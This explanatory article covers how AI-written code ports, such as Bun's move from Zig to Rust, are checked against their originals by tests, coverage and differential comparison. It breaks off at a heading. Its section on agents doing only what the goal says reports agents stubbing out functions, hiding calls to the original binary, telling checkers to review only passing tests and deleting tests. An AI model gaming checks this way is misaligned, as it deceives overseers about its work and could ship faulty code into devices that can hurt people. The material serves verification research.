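# Trusting AI-Written Code in Safety-Critical Systems: How Machine-Made Ports Are Verified and How Much Human Review They Need

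## What it means for a port to behave like the original

A port is a program rewritten in another programming language and intended to behave as the original does. IBM was moving COBOL programs to Java more than twenty years ago, according to *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026). Much of today's work is from C to Rust. C lets a program read and write memory that does not belong to it, which has long led to crashes and break-ins. Rust's compiler rejects most mistakes of that sort. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds a programme called TRACTOR to automate the translation from C to Rust. AI agents can now port a whole program in days, faster than people can read the result.

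When a machine rewrites a working program that may control something dangerous, people need a reason to trust the new version before they run it. The obvious safeguard is full human review, in which a person reads and approves every line before deployment. If there isn't time for that, they need other evidence, and most of the options involve comparing the port with the program it replaces.

The stakes are highest in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause grave damage. LeVasseur (2026), in *What does it take to ship Rust in safety-critical?*, gives vehicles, airplanes, medical devices and industrial automation as examples, and reports that Rust already runs in certified mobile robots and intensive-care patient monitors (both below the highest integrity level that safety standards use to grade software). LeVasseur does not present any of these as a machine-made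 port, though. Most of the large ports documented so far, including that of the JavaScript runtime Bun, are of ordinary software, so applying their lessons to a brake controller requires extrapolation.

### The original as answer key

Testing a program requires an oracle, which is something that determines whether an output is right. For new code, the oracle is usually a person or a requirements document, and both are slow to use and full of gaps. For a port, it is usually the original program, which produces the expected result for any input, including one that nobody thought of when writing the requirements. This is the main reason a port is easier to check than new code of the same size.

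Someone still has to choose what to compare. Observable behaviour means the program's outputs, its effects on the outside world, its crashes and, where it matters, its timing. In the TRACTOR benchmark, Okhravi and colleagues compare the text a program prints, its error messages, its return code and the files it changes. For a library, they compare the state it returns to its caller. They measure speed separately from correctness, which makes sense for a command-line tool. For a brake controller, timing has to be part of correctness, because applying the right force after the deadline is a failure.

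A faithful port also reproduces any bugs in the original. Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026), in *HEIMDALL*, used language models to port 115 eBPF programs, which are small programs that run inside the Linux kernel to filter network traffic or monitor the machine. They proved 109 of the ports equivalent to their originals, under conditions described below. They also found nine bugs in the originals, eight of which the developers have since acknowledged and fixed. For example, two monitoring tools silently cut command names short because they measured the size of a memory address (8 bytes) instead of the size of the text stored there (16 bytes).

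A reported difference can therefore mean either that the port is wrong or that it has repaired a fault in the original. Dasu and colleagues point out that forcing the port to match can restore the bug, while accepting every difference can hide a mistranslation. In their system, a language model sorts the differences, and a developer can then accept or reject each alleged bug in the original. They had no specification (a precise statement of what a program must do), so they could not check whether either program did what its author intended.

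If safety-critical software has run for twenty years without an accident, that record is evidence that it is safe, and some of that evidence can also apply to a port that behaves identically. But the port also has every fault that those twenty years of service did not trigger.

### One function and its one bad input

"Behaves identically" can be hard to define even for a very small function. The C function below returns the absolute value of a whole number, and a natural Rust port follows it.

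```c
int magnitude(int x) { return x < 0 ? -x : x; }
```

```rust
fn magnitude(x: i32) -> i32 { x.abs() }
```

On common machines, both functions work on 32-bit integers, which run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. They agree on all 4,294,967,296 possible inputs except −2,147,483,648, whose absolute value is one too large to fit.

This case is undefined behaviour in C, so the compiled program may do anything. Svoboda's *Educational Undefined Behavior White Paper* quotes the current definition, which covers erroneous constructs or data for which the standard "imposes no requirements". An older text of the standard, ISO's *undefined behavior* (2005), gives integer overflow as an example. C's ready-made absolute-value function does not avoid the problem, because The Open Group's *abs* also leaves the behaviour undefined when the result does not fit.

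In practice, a typical compiled C program returns −2,147,483,648 again. Processors negate a number by flipping all its bits and adding one. The lowest number is a 1 followed by thirty-one 0s. Flipping its bits gives a 0 followed by thirty-one 1s, and adding one restores the original number. Programmers can't rely on this result, because compilers may optimise on the assumption that overflow never happens and so delete a later check for a negative result.

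Rust does have a rule for this input, but it depends on how the code is compiled. According to the Rust documentation, code in debug mode (the setting programmers use while developing) will panic, or stop with an error, while optimised code returns −2,147,483,648 without an error. Copying the C line by line would not avoid this, because Rust also counts plain negation of the lowest number as an overflow, according to a passage from the language manual quoted in the forum thread *The Rust Reference is underspecified about how overflow would behave*.

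### Equivalence and refinement

Is the Rust version a correct port? That depends on which of two definitions one adopts. Write Beh(P) for the set of everything program P can do, where each element is a trace: a record of the inputs it received, its dealings with the outside world and its final result. Equivalence means that both programs behave identically on every permitted input:

Beh(port) = Beh(original)

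Refinement asks for less. Everything the port can do must be something the original was allowed to do:

Beh(port) ⊆ Beh(original)

If the original allows exactly one outcome for each input, and the port always produces some outcome, the two definitions coincide. They can differ when the original allows several outcomes. Suppose a C program adds the results of two functions, one of which prints A and the other B. C does not specify which function runs first, so the program may print AB or BA. Rust evaluates the operands from left to right, so the port always prints AB. The port refines the original without being equivalent to it, and few people would call it wrong. Compiler writers already work to the refinement definition. The draft C++ standard, in its chapter *General principles*, requires a compiled program to show the same observable behaviour as one of the executions that the language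 permits.

Undefined behaviour is the extreme case. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, assign it every possible trace. For the C function above, that gives

Beh(original) = {(x, |x|) : x ≠ −2³¹} ∪ {(−2³¹, r) : r is any outcome at all}

No real port can *equal* this set, because no real program does everything at once. Many ports refine it, including some silly ones. The table compares these ports with the C source and the old binary, the compiled program that has been running all these years.

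| Port, given −2,147,483,648 | Outcome | Refines the C source? | Matches the old binary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x.abs()`, debug build | stops | yes | no |
| `x.abs()`, ordinary release build | −2,147,483,648 | yes | yes |
| A port that returns 7 for this one input | 7 | yes | no |

Okhravi and colleagues treat the compiled C program as the reference for correct behaviour. Their rule is that "C means what LLVM does" (LLVM is the compiler toolkit on their test machines). If the compiled program reliably gives some output, the port must give it too, even where the C standard requires nothing. They apply the rule cautiously, and for now their automatic scoring skips inputs known to trigger undefined behaviour. They say the best way to handle such cases is unclear. There are arguments both for keeping the old behaviour and for stopping with an error, but they consider silently changing the result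 the worst option.

Kim and colleagues favor refinement over strict equality. They had a language model port 519 small C programs to Rust. The programs averaged 13 lines and were mostly textbook algorithms, none of them safety-critical. An older checking tool rejected 32 ports that they had proved correct, because it required strictly equal outputs, for example where the C program was undefined and the Rust program panicked. Their own tool has a related weakness. It compares the programs after they are compiled to LLVM's intermediate language, and by then the C compiler has often fixed what an overflow does. Of the 26 differences it reported, 23 were false alarms, and 20 of those came from signed integer overflow, which also causes the problem in the absolute-value function.

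For a safety-critical port, neither definition seems to be enough alone. Refinement of the source doesn't constrain the port on inputs where the C behavior is undefined, so the table's port that returns 7 passes. Matching the old binary preserves whatever behavior the surrounding equipment has come to depend on, but it also turns compiler accidents into requirements. A sensible team would want refinement everywhere, plus a list of the inputs on which the original is undefined, with a human decision about each.

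Another option is to narrow the permitted inputs. If the sensor behind `magnitude` can only deliver values between −10,000 and 10,000, the C and Rust versions are equivalent. Dasu and colleagues similarly prove equivalence on the condition that every call to a kernel helper function succeeds and that memory nobody has written to reads as zero. Their proof doesn't cover runs in which a helper fails, so somebody has to examine those separately.

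Researchers in this field use terms loosely, so it is useful to check what a claim of equivalence covers. *SpeC2Rust* (2026) reports "complete end-to-end semantic equivalence" for eight ported projects, meaning that the ports passed the originals' end-to-end tests. Okhravi and colleagues also rely on tests but explicitly decline to call their result semantic equivalence.

### Why a stop can matter

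A controller using this function might have to cut power to a motor whenever `magnitude(error)` exceeds a limit. If a broken sensor reports the lowest possible number, `magnitude` returns −2,147,483,648 in the release build. That is below any positive limit, so the motor keeps running at the largest error the system can represent. The old C binary would typically have done the same, so a test comparing the port's output with the binary's would pass.

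With the debug build's behaviour, the control program stops. Whether that is better depends on the machine. A factory press can be designed to brake when its controller stops responding, but an aircraft in flight needs its controller to keep running. The Rust Foundation's *Types and Traits*, a draft coding guideline for safety-critical Rust, rules out relying on silent wrap-around and adds that abrupt termination is "usually not suitable" either. It says programmers should handle overflow explicitly. The draft's own example of compliant code, however, checks an addition for overflow and then panics if it finds one. Programmers can also easily overlook where such stops might happen. The abstract of *Overflowing with Fear*, a 2025 Linux Plumbers Conference session on the Linux kernel, criticises Rust for turning overflows and out-of-range array accesses into panics without warning the programmer.

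The Rust documentation suggests a different function, `unsigned_abs`, for people who want neither outcome. It returns a type that has no negative numbers and can hold 2,147,483,648. If the limit check were adjusted to that type, the motor would lose power as it should. A strict comparison with the old binary would flag this port as an error, even though it behaves best here.

### What the Rust compiler guarantees

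People often treat Rust's compiler as a partial substitute for review, and to some extent it is. In ordinary "safe" code, it enforces rules that prevent undefined behaviour, such as using memory after the program has released it or letting two threads change the same data at once. The compiler does not enforce all of these rules in unsafe code, which Rust confines to marked blocks. The Rust documentation's *Behavior considered undefined* makes the programmer responsible for ensuring that no safe code calling the unsafe code can trigger undefined behaviour. Undefined behaviour affects the whole program, even when it occurs in a C function that the Rust code calls.

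Safe Rust can still contain deadlocks, memory leaks, integer overflow and logic errors, all of which the Rust documentation lists under *Behavior not considered unsafe*. A port of `magnitude` that left out the negation and always returned `x` would compile without any warning. Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote in January 2026 that Rust code that compiles is roughly correct. In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, the language designer Matsakis (2026) quotes the remark and sees some truth in it, since strict types keep AI agents on track. But Matsakis also describes agents that pass the first few tests and then turn out to have missed the intended logic completely, and concludes that types cannot show "the presence of correctness".

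Still, the compiler saves substantial checking work. A firmware engineer on certified mobile robots told LeVasseur's group that it covers roughly 90% of what the team used to check with external tools. The estimate comes from a safety-critical project, but it is one engineer's, and those tools never checked whether a program behaved like an older one.

### Two ways to make a port

How much of this protection a port has depends on how it was made. A rule-based translator such as C2Rust converts C construct by construct, so the result stays close to the original, but most of it is unsafe code. Okhravi and colleagues illustrate this with a program that prints "Hello World". A skilled Rust programmer needs three lines, while C2Rust produces eleven, including an unsafe block and a call to C's own printing function. The compiler can guarantee little about such code, and a reviewer has trouble seeing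 what it is for.

Language models tend to write readable Rust. None of the eight *SpeC2Rust* ports contains unsafe code. But models do not always manage this unprompted. Dasu and colleagues examined 152 machine translations and found that 21 discarded the error result of a call that can fail, the sort of carelessness that the move to Rust was supposed to end.

Making a port readable also adds risk, because the model has to restructure the code. It may replace a loop with a library call, or an array with a growable list, and each substitution could change what happens on some rare input. With a rule-based translator, someone could in theory prove the rules correct once, and that proof would cover every port the translator makes. According to Kim and colleagues, nobody has done this for any existing C-to-Rust translator. A language model has no fixed rules to prove correct. Each port therefore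 has to be checked against its original.

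## Running the original's test suite on the port

Most programs worth porting already have tests, and running them on the port is usually the easiest check. A test gives the program an input and compares the result with one that somebody wrote down earlier. If the original passes a test and the port fails it, the port has a regression, meaning that something that used to work no longer does.

The old tests often won't run on the port, though, because developers tend to write tests in the same language as the program. For example, a C test that checks a C data structure won't work on a Rust port, which doesn't contain that structure.

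### Making the tests work for both programs

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes its own procedure in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*. Most of the work on the tests comes before any porting:

1. Sort the existing tests. Some call the program from outside, for example by running a command and reading what it prints. Others depend on internal functions that the port will not have.
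2. Rewrite the outside tests so that they can run against either program. Separate AI agents look for rewritten tests that demand less than the old ones did.
3. Run the tests on the original, which should pass.
4. Run them on deliberately broken code, which should fail.
5. Run them on the port and let agents repair it until it passes. The agents study each failure against both programs. If the same failure keeps turning up, the developer changes the translation rule behind it and regenerates the affected files.

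Tests that depend on the original's internals are hard to reuse on the port. A developer can rewrite some of them to call the program from outside, by finding an input that makes it use the internal function in the way the test requires. The developer has to drop the rest, along with any odd cases they covered.

Porting in small steps avoids some of that loss. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, describe a tool built at Intel that translates one C function or data structure at a time. It adds a wrapper to each translated piece so the remaining C code can still call it. Each step leaves a working program, part C and part Rust, that the project's tests can run on. The wrappers need unsafe code, so the last step removes them.

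Some programs have no usable tests. When Mike Krieger of Anthropic ported a Python tool to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend, he had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both programs and reported any difference. Claude then wrote a larger test suite and ran it four nights in a row, fixing what broke. According to Anthropic, this caught small faults that no list of scenarios would have predicted. Such testing may be enough for an office tool whose users can report a fault the next morning, but it would be very weak evidence for an infusion pump.

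### Measuring how much the tests check

A port can pass because it is right or because the tests check very little. Developers use three measures to tell how thorough a test suite is:

- Line coverage = lines that at least one test runs ÷ all lines that can run
- Branch coverage = outcomes of decisions that the tests reach ÷ all possible outcomes
- Mutation score = planted faults that the tests detect ÷ all planted faults

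Here is the absolute-value function again, spread over several lines:

```c
int magnitude(int x) {
    if (x < 0)
        x = -x;
    return x;
}
```

Suppose the only test checks that `magnitude(-5)` is 5. It runs all three lines of the body, so line coverage is 3 ÷ 3, or 100%. But the condition `x < 0` can be true or false, and the test only covers the true case, so branch coverage is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. Adding a test that `magnitude(3)` is 3 raises branch coverage to 100%.

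To get a mutation score, someone plants faults one at a time and runs both tests on each broken version.

| Planted fault | Result for −5 | Result for 3 | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete `x = -x` | −5 | 3 | yes |
| Change `x < 0` to `x > 0` | −5 | −3 | yes |
| Delete the condition, so that `x` always changes sign | 5 | −3 | yes |
| Change `x < 0` to `x < -1` | 5 | 3 | no |

The score is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%, even though line and branch coverage are both perfect. Coverage only measures which code ran. The mutation score also depends on whether a test would have noticed a wrong answer. A third test, that `magnitude(-1)` is 1, detects the last fault and brings the score to 100%. (Some changes, such as `x <= 0` for `x < 0`, make no difference to any result, so no test can detect them and testers leave them out of the count.)

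If coverage is low, AI can write more tests. Arvinte and Cornelius asked Claude Mythos Preview to reach 100% branch coverage on 68 small C libraries. It averaged 88%, at a mean cost of about $13 per library. In the two libraries where coverage stayed low, the researchers confirmed that no test could raise it by calling the public functions. When models ported the libraries with these tests as a guide, they did as well as with expert-written tests.

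Tests that cover the original well may not cover the port well. For example, Rust checks that every array index is in range, but many C programs don't. A Rust port of such a program can therefore stop with an error that the original doesn't have, and the old tests may never trigger it.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is one of the most detailed accounts of a large port. Bun runs JavaScript outside the web browser, and developers also use it to install packages, bundle code and run tests. It gets more than 22 million downloads a month, but it is not safety-critical. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, wrote the original in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, as in C. He moved it to Rust because of years of memory leaks and crashes. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he did much of the port with an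 unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so his account is not independent.

The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Its tests were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same test files worked on both versions and nobody had to sort or rewrite them. On Linux the suite has 60,624 tests, with about 1.39 million individual checks. Willison (2026), in a note also titled *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, calls the test suite a crucial enabling factor.

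Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a rulebook. Agents then went through every field of every data structure to work out how long the memory behind it had to last. Rust's compiler needs that information, whereas in Zig the programmer keeps track of it. Sumner read through the results before going on.

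The next step was a trial on three files. According to Anthropic, one agent translated them by following the rulebook, another translated them as an experienced Rust engineer would, and a third turned the differences into new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through all 1,448 files.

At the start of the full translation, agents working in the same folder kept undoing one another's changes, so Sumner banned the commands responsible. Up to 64 agents then ran at once and wrote as many as 1,300 lines a minute, with other agents reviewing every line. "Absolutely none of it worked yet," Sumner writes. The agents divided up about 16,000 compiler errors and worked through them. The program then crashed as soon as it started, and the agents fixed that before moving on to the tests.

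On the first complete run on Bun's build servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 failed, and a day and a half after that every test passed on Linux. Windows took longest, but on 14 May 2026, 11 days after the start, the port passed on all six platforms (macOS, Linux and Windows, each on two types of processor). Sumner merged it that day, making it the main version of Bun, though not yet a release. The change added just over a million lines. The AI use cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers a year.

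Sumner rarely corrected code by hand. Sumner mostly watched what the agents produced and, when something went wrong, changed their instructions and had them redo the work. Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried a number of commands, and compared a lot of the Rust with the Zig side by side, but these checks were not a full human review.

Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, but some tests did change. *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (michaellady, 2026), a private person's AI-assisted audit, lists edits made in the last 48 hours before the merge to tests of how deeply nested a file can be before Bun runs out of stack memory. These edits probably have an innocent explanation. Sumner describes a test that expected an error at 25,000 levels of nesting, but the port uses less stack memory, so it read the file without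 an error. A port doesn't need to reproduce a limit like that. Still, a pass means less when people have adjusted the tests to suit the port, and a safety-critical project would want a written reason for each change. The audit also found that the tests were the only standard for judging the port's behavior, because the process never compared the Zig and Rust builds directly.

### The regressions that the tests missed

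By 8 July, people had found 19 regressions in the port, and Bun's developers had fixed them all. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, which seems low. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Sumner explains four of the regressions.

In Zig, the argument of an `assert` always runs. The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from release builds, along with everything inside it. One of these checks also did some real work:

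```rust
debug_assert!(dev.client_graph.insert_stale(&rfr.import_source, false)? == react_refresh_index);
```

The call to `insert_stale` adds a file to the list that Bun's development server uses to reload changed code. Release builds omitted the call, which broke reloading for some projects that use the React library, while debug builds worked correctly.

Another regression involved text stored in two-byte units. The Zig code ignored any byte left over at the end. The Rust library function that replaced that code panics instead, so a file with an odd number of bytes could crash the whole process.

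The third came from unfinished translation. An agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects have. Reaching this lower limit also triggered an indexing mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code, where it had been almost impossible to reach, so a port can activate old faults as well as add new ones.

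The last one was cosmetic. Bun's messages contain colour markers, which the Zig code processed before inserting values such as package names. The port processed the markers afterwards, which sometimes damaged the names. For example, the package `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr`.

Sumner doesn't say why the suite missed these faults, but it's possibly because each appears only under an unusual condition: a release build with a particular kind of React project, an odd number of bytes, several hundred thousand file names, or a package name formatted as a link. Higher line coverage might not have helped much, because a test with an even number of bytes runs the same line of the port as one with an odd number. Reading the two versions side by side is also unlikely to reveal a fault when the code looks identical in both.

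More regressions have turned up since. The first stable release of the port came out on 20 August, and Sumner's release notes of 4 September, *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred, 2026), list 15 faults as regressions in it. For example, some network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, some downloads were cut short, and Macs failed to find certain addresses on private networks. Sumner doesn't say how many of these came from the port. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) describes many other changes in the release, including new features and fixes for more than 2,900 issues. Ordinary development causes regressions too, and Bun 1.4.2 fixed one introduced in 1.4.1. So 19 is a minimum, and nobody has published a better count.

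This trade-off seems to have worked well for Bun. Sumner says the new version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version, and that when Anthropic moved its coding tool Claude Code to the port in June, "barely anyone noticed". The trade-off is harder to justify in a safety-critical system. A request that times out early is a nuisance in a web tool, but the same mistake in a device waiting for a sensor reading could injure someone.

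### Agents that do what the goal says and no more

An agent told to make code compile or pass tests may do so without porting the program. When Sumner asked for all parts of Bun to compile, some agents replaced functions that had errors with stubs, placeholders that do no real work. Agents also started writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later both behaviors had stopped.

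Stubs are particularly dangerous when the compiler is the only check. Arvinte and Cornelius ported a command-line program based on libgit2, a version-control library, deliberately without using its tests. Claude Opus 4.6 turned about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust that compiled and contained no unsafe code. The help command worked, but others crashed immediately. The port had stubs in place of several file operations, and one comparison checked whether two values were at the same memory address instead of whether they were equal. A developer with an AI assistant needed about eight hours and $6.50 to get the program through its benchmark script.

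Tests make cheating harder, but agents can tamper with the tests too. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, a system in which some AI agents port a program and others check and manage them. In one experiment, the researchers asked Reboot to port a 23,000-line interpreter in a single step. The translating agent produced a program that simply called the original C binary. After the system caught this, the managing agent decided the task was too complex and gave up. When the researchers removed the option to give up and tried again, the manager told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed. An automatic second check started with a fresh manager, which did the same. In a different port, a checking agent deleted 21 tests that it was supposed to update.

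A port that contains a hidden call to the original program will pass any comparison of outputs, because both sets of outputs come from the original. To detect this, someone has to inspect the port's code or run it on a machine where the original isn't installed.

It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. People had to step in 29 times across Reboot's six main ports, and Wang and colleagues classify six of those interventions as correcting agents that had gone off track. Some of those agents had only stalled, and the count leaves out anything that nobody noticed. The experiments also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind today's best models.

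### Tests that the agents have not seen

Even an agent that doesn't cheat may stop working on a port as soon as it passes the tests it was given. One remedy is to withhold some tests from it. Wang and colleagues did this with six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language, though none of the six is safety-critical.

Reboot first removes features from the C program one by one, until a JavaScript interpreter, for example, can only print text. It translates this tiny version into Rust and then restores the features in order. Every stage is a complete program, so it can run the tests for the features it has. Each port took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780. People intervened 1 to 11 times per port, for about five minutes each time.

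Separately, one researcher spent 10 to 20 hours per program preparing, partly with AI help, tests that the agents never saw. The expected results came from running the original. The table gives the outcome.

| Interpreter | Lines of C | Line coverage of the provided tests | Provided tests passed | Unseen tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 8,325 | 88% | 851 of 851 | 92% |
| awk | 6,332 | 74% | 279 of 279 | 79% |
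| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 85% | 134 of 134 | 79% |
| mujs | 17,090 | 88% | 187 of 187 | 75% |
| picoc | 8,486 | 81% | 154 of 154 | 70% |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 81% | 83 of 83 | 62% |

All six ports passed every test they were given but failed a substantial share of the other tests. Line coverage didn't predict the results well, since awk had the lowest coverage and the second-best result. The number of tests may matter more, since wren had by far the most and pocketpy the fewest, but that is only a guess based on six programs and one run of each.

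The most telling comparison is between two ports of mujs, a JavaScript interpreter. Wang and colleagues made one with the step-by-step removal of features and one without it, and both passed all 187 provided tests. They then ran the official JavaScript conformance tests on both ports, using only the 9,853 that the original passes. One port passed 84% of them and the other 36%, a difference that the provided tests did not detect.

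Bun's suite is far larger, so its port is probably much closer to the original than these are. But Sumner doesn't report how the port did on tests the agents hadn't seen, which would have been useful evidence. Any team with a large suite can get this evidence by holding back, say, a fifth of the tests until the port is finished.

Reboot's ports were also slower, taking 1.16 to 2.62 times as long as the C versions to run all the provided tests. That slowdown is tolerable in an interpreter but might be too much for a brake controller.

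### How TRACTOR scores a port

DARPA's programme also relies on tests. Its second set of problems has 80 C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each, chosen because they use memory in ways that are hard to translate. The programme scores ports by the percentage of all tests they pass and by the number of projects whose ports pass every test. Arvinte and Cornelius, who take part in the programme, report both scores for their tool with two models.

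| Model | Test results given to the model during porting? | Tests passed | Projects passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | no | 87.8% | 63 of 80 |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 92.1% | 70 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 99.0% | 73 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 99.4% | 75 of 80 |

The last column is the one to look at when deciding whether to deploy a port. Five of the 80 projects still had at least one known fault or had failed altogether, despite the score of 99.4%. Passing every test can also be weak evidence, because some projects have only one test and the tests leave out undefined behaviour.

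### What a perfect result leaves open

The absolute-value function is an example of that gap. Its three tests, with the inputs −5, 3 and −1, achieve 100% line coverage, 100% branch coverage and a perfect mutation score. Yet all three ports in the earlier table pass them, including the one that returns 7 for the lowest number. Wang and colleagues found the same difference between debug and release builds in a real program. An input that once exploited an integer overflow in mujs stops the debug build of their port, but the release build keeps running.

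An experienced tester would probably test the lowest number too, since faults often occur at the limits of a range. But if the tester copies the expected result from the old C binary, the test will reject `unsigned_abs`, the version that behaves best.

There is also a limit to what any number of passing tests can show. If a port fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and the tests are a random sample of those uses, the chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. Bun's 60,624 tests are not a random sample, but even if they were, passing all of them would only show, with 95% confidence, that the port fails less than about once in 20,000 uses. If each run of a controller's main loop counts as one use, a controller that runs the loop 100 times a second reaches 20,000 uses in less than four minutes.

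## Comparing original and port on the same inputs

In differential testing, a script runs the original program and the port on the same inputs, often millions of them, and reports every difference. Because the original can supply an expected result for any input, the comparison isn't limited to the inputs that somebody thought to put in a test suite. The method is much older than AI coding; *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) cites a description from 1998.

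### The procedure

In outline, for a port from C to Rust:

```text
saved = empty list
repeat until time runs out:
    x = generate an input
    a = normalise(run the original on x, converted for C)
    b = normalise(run the port on x, converted for Rust)
    if a and b differ:
        shrink x as far as the difference allows
        add x to saved
        repair the port until it matches the original on everything in saved
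```

C and Rust store data differently, so the script has to convert each input for both programs and then convert their results into a form it can compare. A careless conversion can hide a fault. The C library libcsv, which reads comma-separated tables, can report a field with nothing in it as a null pointer ("no value") and a field consisting of two quotation marks as empty text. Hassnain found a Rust port that cannot make this distinction, so `a,,b` and `a,"",b` look the same to its users. A script that turned null pointers into empty text before comparing would have missed the fault.

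Normalising outputs before comparing them removes differences that don't matter, such as folder names in error messages, but it can also hide real faults. When RustMap, an AI translation system, ported the compression tool bzip2, its check ran the port's output through a recovery program for damaged archives before comparing anything. According to Hassnain, the port wrote 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every file, which ordinary bzip2 rejects. The recovery program salvaged the data, so the check passed.

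An input that exposes a difference may be thousands of lines long when only one line causes the difference. Shrinking removes parts of the input for as long as the difference persists. If one number in a list of 1,024 is the cause, ten halvings isolate it, and whoever repairs the port has much less to look at. The script keeps the small input and reruns it after later repairs, in case the fault returns.

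Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, automated most of this loop. A language model ported 50 C files averaging 40 lines, 30 of which were embedded automotive code. The automotive files bring the study closer to safety-critical systems than most research on ports, though plenty of software in a car is not safety-critical. When the compiler rejected a port, or the comparison found an input on which the port and the original behaved differently, the system sent the error back to the model. The table shows how often at least one of five runs succeeded with GPT-4o mini.

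| Attempts allowed per run | Port compiles | Comparison also finds no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% |
| 2 | 98% | 78% |
| 5 | 100% | 79% |

Nearly all the gain came from the first repair. The success rate was 12% higher for the public files than for the automotive ones, which have more branches. GPT-4o mini is now an old model. Newer models in the study did better on the first attempt, but they too gained about 20% from the first round of feedback. A port counted as a success if no difference appeared before time ran out. Weiss and colleagues consider this a strong indication of equivalence for such small functions, but not proof.

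### Choosing the inputs

Random inputs rarely get far into a program. If a file format begins with four fixed bytes, only one random file in 4.3 billion gets past the first check. Fuzzing, which means testing with very many automatically generated inputs, usually gets around this by recording coverage, which is the code each input runs. When an input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and tries variations on it. If the program checks the four bytes one at a time, the fuzzer can find them one at a time, in thousands of attempts instead of billions.

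That doesn't help with the absolute-value function `magnitude`, though, because the function runs the same lines for the lowest number as for −5, which gives the fuzzer no basis for favoring the lowest number.

An AI agent can search for inputs on which the original and the port behave differently. In *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had one agent port a program while a second agent read both versions and built a fuzzer tailored to them. When the second agent found such inputs, the first had to repair the port. They tested the method on 63 command-line utilities, which averaged 473 lines and were not safety-critical. The method improved correctness by up to 36.7% over a setup in which the second agent only tried to raise line coverage. On six of the programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with this loop passed 98.2%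 of the tests, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 without it passed 94.7%.

Fuzzers also produce many inputs that would never occur in service. To test with realistic inputs, a developer can record what the original program receives in daily use and replay it to both programs. Common situations then appear as often as they do in reality, but rare ones may be missing. A year of recordings from one car might not include an emergency stop on ice with a faulty wheel sensor.

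### Running both programs side by side

Parallel running extends this comparison to live inputs. The port receives the same inputs as the original, but only the original's output has any effect, so a wrong answer from the port harms nobody. A log records the differences between the two outputs. The developer has to disconnect the port's outputs from the outside world, or an infusion pump might deliver every dose twice.

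Controllers pose a further problem because their outputs influence their next inputs. Suppose the original brakes slightly harder than the port would have. The port then receives the lower speed that results, so the comparison doesn't show how the car would have behaved with the port controlling it. This doesn't matter if the outputs always match exactly, but if the comparison tolerates small differences, they could add up once the port controls the car.

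A port within the web browser Ladybird is a well-documented example of parallel running, though not a safety-critical one. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, the browser's founder, Kling (2026), describes porting the front end of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The front end turns a script into a syntax tree (a structured representation of the code) and then into bytecode, the simple instructions that the rest of the engine executes. Kling directed AI agents with hundreds of small prompts and then had different models look for mistakes. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks, while Kling would have expected the same work to take months by hand.

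Kling required the port's output to match the original's byte for byte. All the syntax trees and bytecode matched. The port had no regressions in the 52,898 tests of test262, the standard JavaScript conformance suite, or in Ladybird's own 12,461 tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running and compared their output for every script. Ladybird (2026) reports in its February newsletter that the port is now on by default. One setting brings back the C++ version, and another runs both and checks that they agree.

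Comparing bytecode is much stricter than comparing how a web page behaves. If the port generates a wrong instruction in a part of a script that never runs, the page looks fine but the bytecode differs. However, matching the bytecode meant copying the C++ version's patterns, down to how it assigns storage slots, and Kling admits that the result isn't idiomatic Rust. The cleanup will have to wait until the developers are ready to retire the C++ version. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Willison (2026) writes that comparison with a trusted implementation makes this way of working "much more of a safe bet". It helps that a parser's output depends only on the text it reads, which is rarely true of a controller.

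Krieger's port from Python to TypeScript used a looser comparison, based on the script with seven realistic scenarios. Krieger redesigned the program instead of following its structure, so there were few intermediate results to compare. He treated any change in behaviour as a bug. According to Anthropic, each failing scenario got its own repair agent, and repairs continued until all seven matched. Krieger ran the whole port three times, improving the rules after each run and keeping only the third result. A final check compared the output of every command with the Python version's.

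### What spoils a comparison

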